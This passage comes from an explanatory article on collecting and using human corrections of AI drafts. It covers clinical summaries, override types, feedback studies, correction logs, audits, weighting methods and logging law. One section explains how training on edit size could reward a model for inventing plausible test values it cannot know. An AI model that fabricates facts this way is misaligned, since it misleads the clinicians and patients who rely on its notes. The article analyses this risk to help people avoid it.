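That may be because the labels were unreliable. The program agreed with experts on whether a change was clinical for 18 of 24 edits, and on whether it was grounded for 117 of 150, in the sample from Gemma's drafts. It agreed on whether an edit was global or personal for only 13 of 25, about as often as a coin toss would.

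Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten admissions, judging only how well the earlier notes supported them. In eight, the untrained model's summary was better supported than the summary from the model trained on unfiltered edits. The model trained with the first filter did at least as well as the untrained model in nine of the ten, and the model trained with the stricter filter did so in six. Ten admissions are too few to rank the filters, but the result for unfiltered edits matches the automatic scores.

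The damage may be smaller with real edits. GPT-5.5 added every detail it found only in the clinician's summary, which lengthened Qwen's average draft from 107 words to 305. A busy doctor would probably add less. MIMIC-III may also lack some notes that the clinicians had, in which case some edits only look ungrounded. However, the team saw similar trends when it trained the models on summaries that clinicians had written from scratch, so the problem doesn't depend on how GPT-5.5 edits.

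### Right for the patient, wrong for the model

Suppose a laboratory phones a doctor with a patient's potassium level, and the doctor adds "Potassium was 4.1 this morning" to the AI's draft. The edit is correct and improves the note. But a model trained to imitate the note is given only the earlier records, which don't mention the test. Over many such examples, it can learn that similar notes often give a potassium level and which levels are common. Without this patient's result, it will write a plausible number.

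Training on the size of the edit could encourage the same guess. Suppose doctors add such a sentence to 60% of similar notes. If the AI leaves the sentence out, the doctor adds five words in 60% of cases, which averages three changes per note. If the AI always includes it with an invented number, the doctor changes one word in 60% of cases and deletes five words in the other 40%, which averages 2.6. Inventing the number therefore requires fewer changes on average, and the average falls further when doctors overlook the invention and change nothing.

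As a reference answer in a test, the edited note would also penalise a new model that correctly left out the unknown potassium level.

Ungrounded edits can still teach a model something when the missing fact is the same in every case. If the refund policy was not in the AI's prompt, the worker's change to fourteen days is ungrounded, but a model trained on hundreds of these edits will learn the right number. It will then keep using that number after the policy changes. Putting the current policy in the prompt is safer, just as it would be better to send the scribe the laboratory's results than to train it on notes that contain them.

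### Overrides as preferences

Singh and colleagues want to learn from overrides much as developers learn from pairs of chatbot answers. When a clinician rejects a recommendation and does something else, the system would record that the clinician preferred the alternative for that patient. The researchers distinguish five reasons for an override, each calling for a different change.

| Type | Example | What should change |
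|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has said they stopped taking their pills, which the chart doesn't show | The information the system receives |
| Judgment | An experienced doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high for the drug | The recommendation |
| Workflow | The doctor agrees but has no time to explain the drug in this visit | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's information about local rules |
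| Capability | The clinician has never started a patient on this drug | The estimate of the clinician's skill |

Only a judgment override is direct evidence against the recommendation. A context override resembles an ungrounded edit, because the clinician had information that the system lacked.

The capability type leads to what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a system stops giving sound advice because many of its users can't carry it out. In their example, a system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. Of 50 primary care doctors, 35 override the advice because they have little practice with the drug. A system that treats each override as evidence against the drug will stop recommending it, when the doctors need help starting patients on it.

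The proposed remedy gives each clinician's decision a weight that depends on skill in that area of medicine, *κ*, which runs from 0 to 1:

weight = *β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*

Suppose the system decides by a simplified weighted vote, and that the 35 doctors who override have a skill of 0.2 and the 15 who accept have a skill of 0.9. With *β*₀ = 0.1 and *β*₁ = 1, the overrides count for 10.5 and the acceptances for 15, so the system keeps recommending the drug. If *β*₀ is 0.5 instead, the overrides count for 24.5 and the acceptances for 21, so the system stops recommending it. The method therefore protects good advice only if the weights differ enough.

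The system also has to measure each clinician's skill. It would check how well its current model of good treatment predicts their choices, use the new skill estimates to retrain that model, and repeat. This is circular, because if the model initially rates the 35's choices highly, it will predict those choices well and the 35 will look skilled. Singh and colleagues recognise the problem and propose two safeguards. They would base the first skill estimates on credentials and experience, and reject a finished model if the actions it rates highly go with worse results for patients. The second safeguard depends on knowing whether the treatment caused the result, which is hard to establish from ordinary records.

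They also list failures that the weights would not prevent. Skilled clinicians may share a bad habit, which the weights would strengthen. A clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking appears to support them all. And if the system mistakenly stops recommending a drug, clinicians can no longer accept or override that recommendation, so the mistake produces no further evidence, as with the lender that never made another type A loan.

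Singh and colleagues propose a design but report no results, so its predictions are untested. They say that validation is under way. They developed the design while working on a live system at their company, Altitude, so they have an interest in the idea that overrides are valuable. The danger they describe is still plausible, but sorting overrides into the five types would be hard because clinicians rarely record their reasons in a useful form.

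### What users know that models don't

Corrections can mislead in many ways, but Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give good reasons to use them rather than rely on a strong model to check its own work. They asked two models to improve flawed answers, once with a user's feedback and once without. One set had 2,000 answers in which they had planted the faults, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial step, and a language model wrote the feedback. The other set had 1,000 answers from real conversations in which users had objected. The table shows how often the new answer fixed the problem.

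| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted faults, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real objections, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real objections, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The models, especially the larger one, could fix many faults without feedback, but feedback always helped. The results for planted faults are more reliable because the right fix was known. Another language model classified each problem as fixed or not, and its labels agreed well with human judgments on planted faults (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real objections (0.24). For real objections, "fixed" also means only that the new answer did what the user asked, which favors a model that has been shown the request.

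Detailed feedback helped most. When the user said only that the answer was wrong, the gain on planted faults shrank to about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. For answers with cause and effect reversed, such feedback lowered Gemini's success rate from 84.8% to 79.6%, though with about 100 answers of each kind, the drop could be due to chance. A thumbs-down carries about as much information as "wrong", so it may be much less useful than an edit.

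Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that AI judges often miss the benefit of feedback. In cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which answer was better. For planted faults, it chose the fixed answer in 55% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written the answers and 81% when Qwen had. For real objections, the figures were 34% and 54%. The judge seems to have favoured polished style over a corrected fact. A company that trains on corrections and then has an AI judge the result could therefore conclude that the corrections were worthless.

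These experiments changed single answers and did not train the models, but there is some evidence that informal feedback helps in training too. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), training on casual, user-style comments raised a model's accuracy in mathematics from 27% to 32.8%, while training on comments in the style of a professional reviewer raised it to 35.3%. However, GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment, and real users are less helpful.

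The most valuable feedback therefore includes things the model could not have worked out alone, which makes it hard for the model to check. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, call this the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma". Feedback that differs sharply from a model's predictions may contain knowledge the model lacks, or it may just be wrong. Their system has the model predict what users will ask for and compares this with what they did ask for. When the two are far apart, it trains a separate critic to suggest changes to each draft, rather than training the model to answer differently. This limits the harm from bad feedback but doesn't establish whether the feedback was bad.

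### What to find out before using a correction

A developer needs to know whether the AI was wrong, whether it could have known better, and whether the change would suit other users. Hypothetical edits to the refund letter show why all three questions matter.

| Worker's edit | Was the AI wrong? | Could it have known? | Does the change hold for others? | Sensible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five days to fourteen, with the policy in the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Train on it |
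| Five days to fourteen, with no policy in the prompt | Yes | No | Until the policy changes | Add the policy to the prompt |
| Adds a promise the worker made by phone | No, but the draft was incomplete | No | No | Leave it out of training |
| "Dear" to "Hi" | No | No | No | Save it as this worker's preference |
| Fourteen days to five, by mistake | No | Does not apply | No | Discard it |

Human corrections can be wrong, so a separate standard is needed to tell whether the AI made a mistake. In the ear-diagnosis study, clinicians who rejected the AI's advice reached a wrong diagnosis about two thirds of the time.

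Whether the AI could have known depends on what was in its input. In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) tested how well models could predict the next change a user would ask for, using 1,136 real conversations from 2025. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, matched the request within five guesses 47% of the time. The rate was 57% when the request added no new information and 18% when it did. In one example, a user asked for an email to also say that a training session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting, which hadn't come up earlier in the conversation. Even the 18% may overstate what the model could infer, since a fixed list of five popular requests matched 9% of these cases. But a failed prediction doesn't prove that the AI lacked the information, because the user could often have asked for any of several reasonable changes.

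Many corrections don't hold for other users. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not shown that the first recipe was bad. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, a language model classified only 47.9% of real feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into training. They split each message into separate points and class a point as a fix, such as a corrected fact, if an answer couldn't be fully valid without it, or as an optional refinement, such as an analogy from cooking, if it could. Anything else, including unrelated requests, provides no training signal. In real feedback, Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the points as fixes, 42.9% as refinements and 37.7% as neither. Feedback that was relevant, specific and clear enough to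 act on appeared in 50.4% of real tasks, compared with 97.0% of tasks with simulated users, so experiments with simulated feedback probably make learning from users look easier than it is.

Li and colleagues train one part of the system on fixes, which become its default behaviour. A second part checks whether each answer needs a refinement. When they used the same part for both fixes and refinements, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.7% to 67.6%. When they kept the two parts but removed the examples that taught the second one when to leave an answer alone, the score was 57.6%.

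## Recording corrections and estimating the ones that were missed

To sort edits like those to the refund letter, a developer has to compare the draft, the letter the worker sent and the information the AI had at the time. The company often has all three, but in separate, unconnected systems. A small, consistent record would link them for future corrections, and statistical methods can estimate some of what is missing from past logs.

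### A minimal record

The assistant should create a record with a unique identifier as soon as it delivers a draft. If it waits until the worker saves something, it will have no record of abandoned drafts. The table lists the record's fields, with their values for the refund letter.

| Field | Error it prevents | Entry for the refund letter |
|---|---|---|
| Original output, unchanged | An edit overwrites the draft, so the AI seems to have written the right answer | "Your refund will arrive within five days" |
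| Whether a person saw it | An unread draft counts as an approved one | Yes, open for 40 seconds |
| What the person did | A draft that someone copied and then corrected counts as accepted | Copied it, edited it in the mail program and sent it |
| Final version | Nobody can tell what the person changed | "Your refund will arrive within fourteen days" |
| Reason | A change of taste or of plan counts as a fault | Wrong refund period |
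| The AI's input | Training teaches the next model to guess facts it can't know | The complaint and the current refund policy |
| Later outcome | The final version counts as right just because a person wrote it | Refund arrived on day twelve, no further complaint |

A developer can see from this record that the AI had the correct refund period in its input and still got it wrong, so the correction is a good training example. The record should include the policy's wording, because a link will show the wrong text once the company changes the policy.

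The field that records what the person did should allow the value "unknown". If the worker copies the draft and the company can't see what the worker does in the mail program, the entry should be "copied, then unknown" rather than "accepted". This would let a developer exclude the refund draft from the training data even if the company never recovered the correction.

The final version is usually the hardest field to fill because it is in another program. Some logging tools, such as Langfuse, already have a place for it. *Corrected Outputs*, a page in Langfuse's documentation, describes storing a corrected version beside the original and highlighting the differences. An expert can type in the correction, or another program can send it with the original output's identifier, so a company could set up its mail program to send each final letter automatically. The letter shows what the worker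 did, while an expert's later correction shows what the AI should have written. Langfuse allows only one corrected version per output, so a company that wanted both would have to keep one elsewhere.

A complete set of these records would raise the number of right corrections in the log from 150 to 600. The other 400 wrong drafts would mostly still look like acceptances, except those that led to a complaint or some other visible outcome.

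### Random audits

To find errors that nobody noticed, a company can have experts check original outputs drawn at random, whether or not anyone edited them or complained. Suppose they check 400 of the 10,000 drafts and find 40 wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/400) = 0.029

or about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. The total number of drafts hardly matters, and a sample of 400 would be about as precise for a million drafts. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

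The margin of error covers only random sampling error and assumes that the auditors are right. If the true error rate is 10% and they overlook a fifth of the errors, they will measure about 8%, and a larger sample will only make them more confident in the wrong figure. It helps to hide from them whether the worker changed the draft, since an edit suggests there was something to fix.

Auditors have to check the original drafts, because reviewers corrected some errors before the letters reached customers. In a random sample of 400 letters that customers received, auditors would find only about 16 errors.

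If the auditors can also see the log and the sent mail, the same 400 checks show what happened to the errors.

| What happened to the wrong draft | Drafts | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Someone corrected it, and the log has the correction | 6 | 15% |
| Someone corrected it, but only the sent mail shows this | 18 | 45% |
| Nobody corrected it | 16 | 40% |

The reviewers corrected 24 of the 40 errors (60%), and 6 of those 24 corrections were logged, a recording rate of 25%. Neither rate could be calculated from the log alone. Both rates are based on few cases, and the recording rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%.

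Rare errors are difficult for the same reason. If 0.5% of drafts contain a dangerous mistake, a sample of 400 will include two on average, and about one sample in seven will include none. A company worried about such mistakes can check more drafts of the kinds most likely to contain them, as long as it knows each draft's chance of selection and adjusts the estimate for it.

US law already requires random checks in at least one area. The FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, a rule in effect since October 2025, covers software that estimates home values. Institutions that use these estimates in certain mortgage decisions must have controls that include random sample testing and reviews.

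### Weighting recorded corrections

A company that knows how often corrections reach its log can estimate how many did not. The usual method is inverse probability weighting, which counts each observed case as one divided by its chance of being observed. Suppose 90 of the 150 logged corrections concern refunds, where the recording rate is 30%, and 60 concern deliveries, where it is 20%. Each refund correction then stands for 3⅓ corrections and each delivery correction for five:

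90/0.30 + 60/0.20 = 300 + 300 = 600

This recovers the true total and corrects the proportions, since refunds make up 60% of the logged corrections but only half of all corrections. Even if both rates are right, chance alone gives the estimated total a margin of error of about 85 in either direction.

The method can't recover the 400 errors that nobody caught, because no logged correction can represent them. It also can't estimate the missed corrections on subjects where workers never use the assistant's editor, because there are no logged corrections to multiply.

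Weighting also fails when recording depends on something the analyst hasn't measured. Suppose the 300 refund corrections consist of 150 small fixes, half of which are logged, and 150 complete rewrites, a tenth of which are logged. The log then has 75 small fixes and 15 rewrites, 90 in total, as expected. Weighting each by 3⅓ gives the right total but divides it into 250 small fixes and 50 rewrites, so drafts that needed a complete rewrite seem a third as common as they are.

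The total can also be wrong if an analyst estimates the recording rate from workers who volunteer to have their mail compared with the log. If these workers are unusually careful and record 45% of their refund corrections, the estimate for refunds falls from 300 to 200.

### Setting the recording rate in advance

If the company sets the chance of observing a case, an analyst doesn't have to estimate it. The 2022 study *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* tested this with hospital blood tests. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen trained one model each for hematocrit, troponin I and sodium to predict whether a result would be abnormal. They trained each model on 40,000 Stanford orders from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 10,000 from 2020.

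They then simulated alerts that advised doctors not to order a test when a model was very confident of the result. This removed the most predictable results from the data and left mostly the hard ones. The AUROC on the remaining tests was up to 20% below the model's actual AUROC. A hospital that saw only this figure might scrap a tool that was working as intended.

The proposed remedy is to withhold a small share of alerts at random, for example 5%. The corresponding tests go ahead as usual, and each result counts 20 times (1/0.05) to represent the tests that doctors skipped. The team ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the actual AUROC for all the tests, the observed AUROC for the tests that remained, and the weighted AUROC. The weighted AUROC matched the actual one on average at every level of confidence they tried. It became less precise as the share of withheld alerts fell, because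 each remaining result had to represent more missing ones.

Corbin and colleagues considered estimating how often doctors follow alerts and weighting by that estimate. They rejected the idea because doctors probably decide partly on facts that the records don't contain. Their method assumes only that the model's prediction and a random number determine which results are missing, so it needs no assumption about which doctors respond to an alert. To keep this true, the analyst has to ignore test results that the hospital has only because a doctor overrode an alert and ordered the test.

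In another simulation, which used artificial data, a model with a true AUROC of 0.84 appeared to score 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to have a label and 0.91 when easy cases were. Weighting restored 0.84 both times. It also corrected measures that were biased because the label itself affected whether it was missing, but only because the team had set the probability of each label being recorded and could put it into the formula. An analyst working with real data that are missing not at random would not know these probabilities.

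The hospital experiment was also a simulation, in which doctors had ordered every test. In a real hospital, doctors might learn from the alerts and stop ordering predictable tests, and withholding an alert would not recover the missing results.

The same idea could work for the refund letters. The company could pick 5% of drafts at random and have workers finish those inside the assistant, which would log every edit. That sample of 500 drafts would contain about 30 right corrections. Counting each one 20 times would give an estimate of 600 across all drafts, with a margin of error of about 200. The estimate wouldn't depend on why workers usually leave the assistant, as long as they corrected these drafts as they would any others.

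### Guessing who responds

A company can't make the public rate a chatbot's answers, so it has to assume something about who does. Morandi and Viswanathan's method, published in May 2026, makes these assumptions explicit. It is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow the range.

The test began with 5,000 requests from a public dataset, each with four answers. Nearly half the requests were dropped because they fitted none of the 18 topics used to group them. An answer counted as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10, and 62.5% of the answers met that threshold. In the simulation, satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of answers, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users rated up to ten times as often.

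| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| True value | 62.5% |
| Plain average of the ratings | 26.2% |
| Inverse probability weighting by topic | 37.9% |
| Bayesian, with vague assumptions about who rates | 30.0% |
| Bayesian, with specific assumptions about who rates | 54.8% |

Weighting didn't help much because it corrected for the topic but not for how satisfied people were. For example, a topic might have 600 good answers and 400 bad ones. If 5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating, there are 30 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, so 27% of ratings are positive. Weighting by topic multiplies all 110 ratings by the same number, so the share stays at 27%. The same ratings could come from 300 good answers and 700 bad ones if about a tenth of users rated each kind.

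The specific assumptions help to choose between such possibilities. A satisfied user is assumed to have around a 7% chance of leaving a rating, and a dissatisfied user is assumed to be about two and a half times as likely to leave one, though both figures can vary quite widely between topics. The method also assumes that ratings are honest and that, within a topic, only the quality of the answer affects who responds. People who always rate answers, or who rate only when they have time, fit this assumption as long as they are equally common among those who got good and bad answers.

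The best estimate had a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. When Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times with different response rates, the interval contained the true value every time, though it was typically about 40 percentage points wide. The method's intervals are therefore fairly reliable, but they leave a lot of uncertainty.

The test was also favourable to the method, because 7% is the average response rate the simulation used for satisfied users. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally willing to rate, assuming that dissatisfied users rate more often made the method less accurate than the plain average. The method was off by 12.5 points and the plain average by 2.5. (The paper's abstract gives 25 points as the plain average's smallest error, but its detailed results give 2.5.)

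The operator of a chatbot would have to choose the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users rate answers. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest deriving them from the ratings. If 5% of all answers get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, the operator can suppose that half the answers are good, which means that satisfied users rate 10% of the time and dissatisfied users 20%. But a calculation using exactly those rates returns the 50% that the operator assumed. If 80% of answers were good, the same ratings would mean that dissatisfied users were eight times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, rather than twice. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that they allow a wide enough range around each rate to absorb such mistakes. That may be true of moderate mistakes, but a ratio of eight is well outside the range they consider typical.

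They recommend checking the result against a small set of answers that people have judged. If those answers are a random sample, the check is itself an audit, and 400 of them would be enough to estimate the share of good answers to within about five percentage points, much more precisely than the Bayesian method did. The Bayesian method seems most useful where nobody is allowed to read enough conversations to run an audit.

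### Comparing reviewers with one another

Differences between workers can provide some of the missing information. Suppose the company hands out drafts at random, so each worker gets about the same share of wrong ones. The log contains corrections to 6% of one worker's drafts and 1% of a colleague's. Either the colleague corrects fewer drafts or more of the colleague's corrections go unrecorded, and comparing a sample of drafts with the final letters would show which. If the corrections went unrecorded, the first worker's log gives a rough idea of what they were about. If the colleague missed errors, 6% is an approximate minimum for the error rate of both workers' drafts, provided the first worker's corrections were right. The bail studies used differences between lenient and strict judges in much the same way.

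Such comparisons are impossible when everyone acts alike, for example when every hotline worker dismisses a certain kind of call. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose using this agreement as evidence. Organisations usually record only one expert's decision per case, so the team infers agreement by training a model to predict the experts' decisions and checking whether each confident prediction rests on the past decisions of many experts or of only one or two. They use the experts' decision as the training label if the prediction rests on many experts, and the observed outcome otherwise.

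In data from a child-maltreatment hotline, this improved precision for high-risk cases that the usual outcome, removing the child from home, didn't fully capture. But the method assumes that experts who agree are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts can also agree because they share mistakes or prejudices, and that the data alone can't rule this out. If no worker at the refund company knew that the refund period had changed, they would all approve the same wrong letter, and the method would label it correct.

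### What the law asks companies to record

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs for what it calls high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and lending. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to automatically record, throughout their lifetime, events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. The article doesn't mention overrides. Its closest requirement is that logs for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, identify the people who verified the results.

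The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. It does not require anyone to record these interventions. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise.

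The Act therefore covers outputs and protects people's ability to correct them, but it doesn't explicitly require a record of the corrections. A regulator could reasonably argue that a log without overrides is useless for monitoring, though the text doesn't settle this. The Digital Services Act is more direct, since it requires large platforms to publish how many moderation decisions they reversed after complaints.

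The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An assistant that drafts refund letters would probably not count as high-risk.

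A technical standard may fill part of the gap. The draft ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, lists human interventions as one of the draft's three triggers for a log entry, along with routine operation and automated monitoring. According to iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, these include manual interventions and audits, and the draft distinguishes required fields from recommended ones. If the final version keeps this trigger, it will cover corrections more clearly than the Act does. But companies can comply with the Act in other ways, and by October 2026 only one of the standards meant to support it, on quality management, had appeared.

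Bank regulators in the United States used to ask lenders to track overrides but no longer do. They issued guidance on model risk in 2011, which the FDIC (2024), the agency that insures bank deposits, also adopted. It noted that users of almost any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output, and told banks to document these overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track how well they performed. Overrides that were frequent, or that consistently improved on the model, were often a sign that the model needed revision. These instructions covered nearly everything in the minimal record.

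The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that text on 17 April 2026. It still describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and listening to users' feedback, but it doesn't mention overrides. The guidance isn't enforceable, applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks may still track overrides, and regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and announced that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds the new guidance excludes.

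### Privacy, surveillance and time

Recording corrections means storing more personal data. A final letter may contain information the AI never had, such as what a customer said on the phone about an illness. The company would then hold a second copy of this information in a system that developers can read. It can reduce the risk by deleting names, limiting who has access, or keeping the full record for only a random sample of drafts. A 5% sample is enough for the kind of estimate above, though it would provide far fewer corrections for training. If the company deletes records after six months, it can't match a complaint that arrives after eight months to the original draft.

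The record also shows who made each correction, so a manager could use it to find workers who change too many drafts or let too many errors through. Workers who expect this have a reason to make corrections where they won't be recorded, or not to make them. The workers with the most to fear might be those whose corrections are most informative, such as someone who seems slow because they often have to repair bad drafts. Monitoring could then lower the recording rate and bias the corrections that are still recorded.

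Under the AI Act, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. That requirement doesn't limit what the employer does with the log, though other laws may. The employer could replace names with codes and keep the log out of performance reviews. To compare reviewers, it would still need a stable code for each one, and in a team of four a manager could easily guess whose code is whose.

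Incentives can keep corrections out of the log even without surveillance. The FDIC's copy of the 2011 guidance warned that people are less likely to challenge a model when its result is to their advantage. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans, for example, has more reason to question a wrong refusal than a wrong approval. The log would then contain corrections of wrong refusals but few of wrong approvals, however easy it was to use.

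If the workers spent 20 seconds explaining each of their 600 right corrections, it would take them a little over three hours, which is not much for 10,000 letters. Giving reasons would take much more time in a hospital. Even at five seconds each, explaining the 4.2 million overrides at the two Saudi hospitals, most of which came without a useful reason, would have taken about 5,800 hours.

Requiring a reason for each correction also makes correcting a draft slightly harder than accepting it, so a tired worker may accept a doubtful one. The company could instead ask a short question about a random tenth of all drafts, whether or not the worker had changed them. It would get reasons for about 60 of the 600 corrections and would also learn why workers left some of the other drafts unchanged, including whether they had read them.
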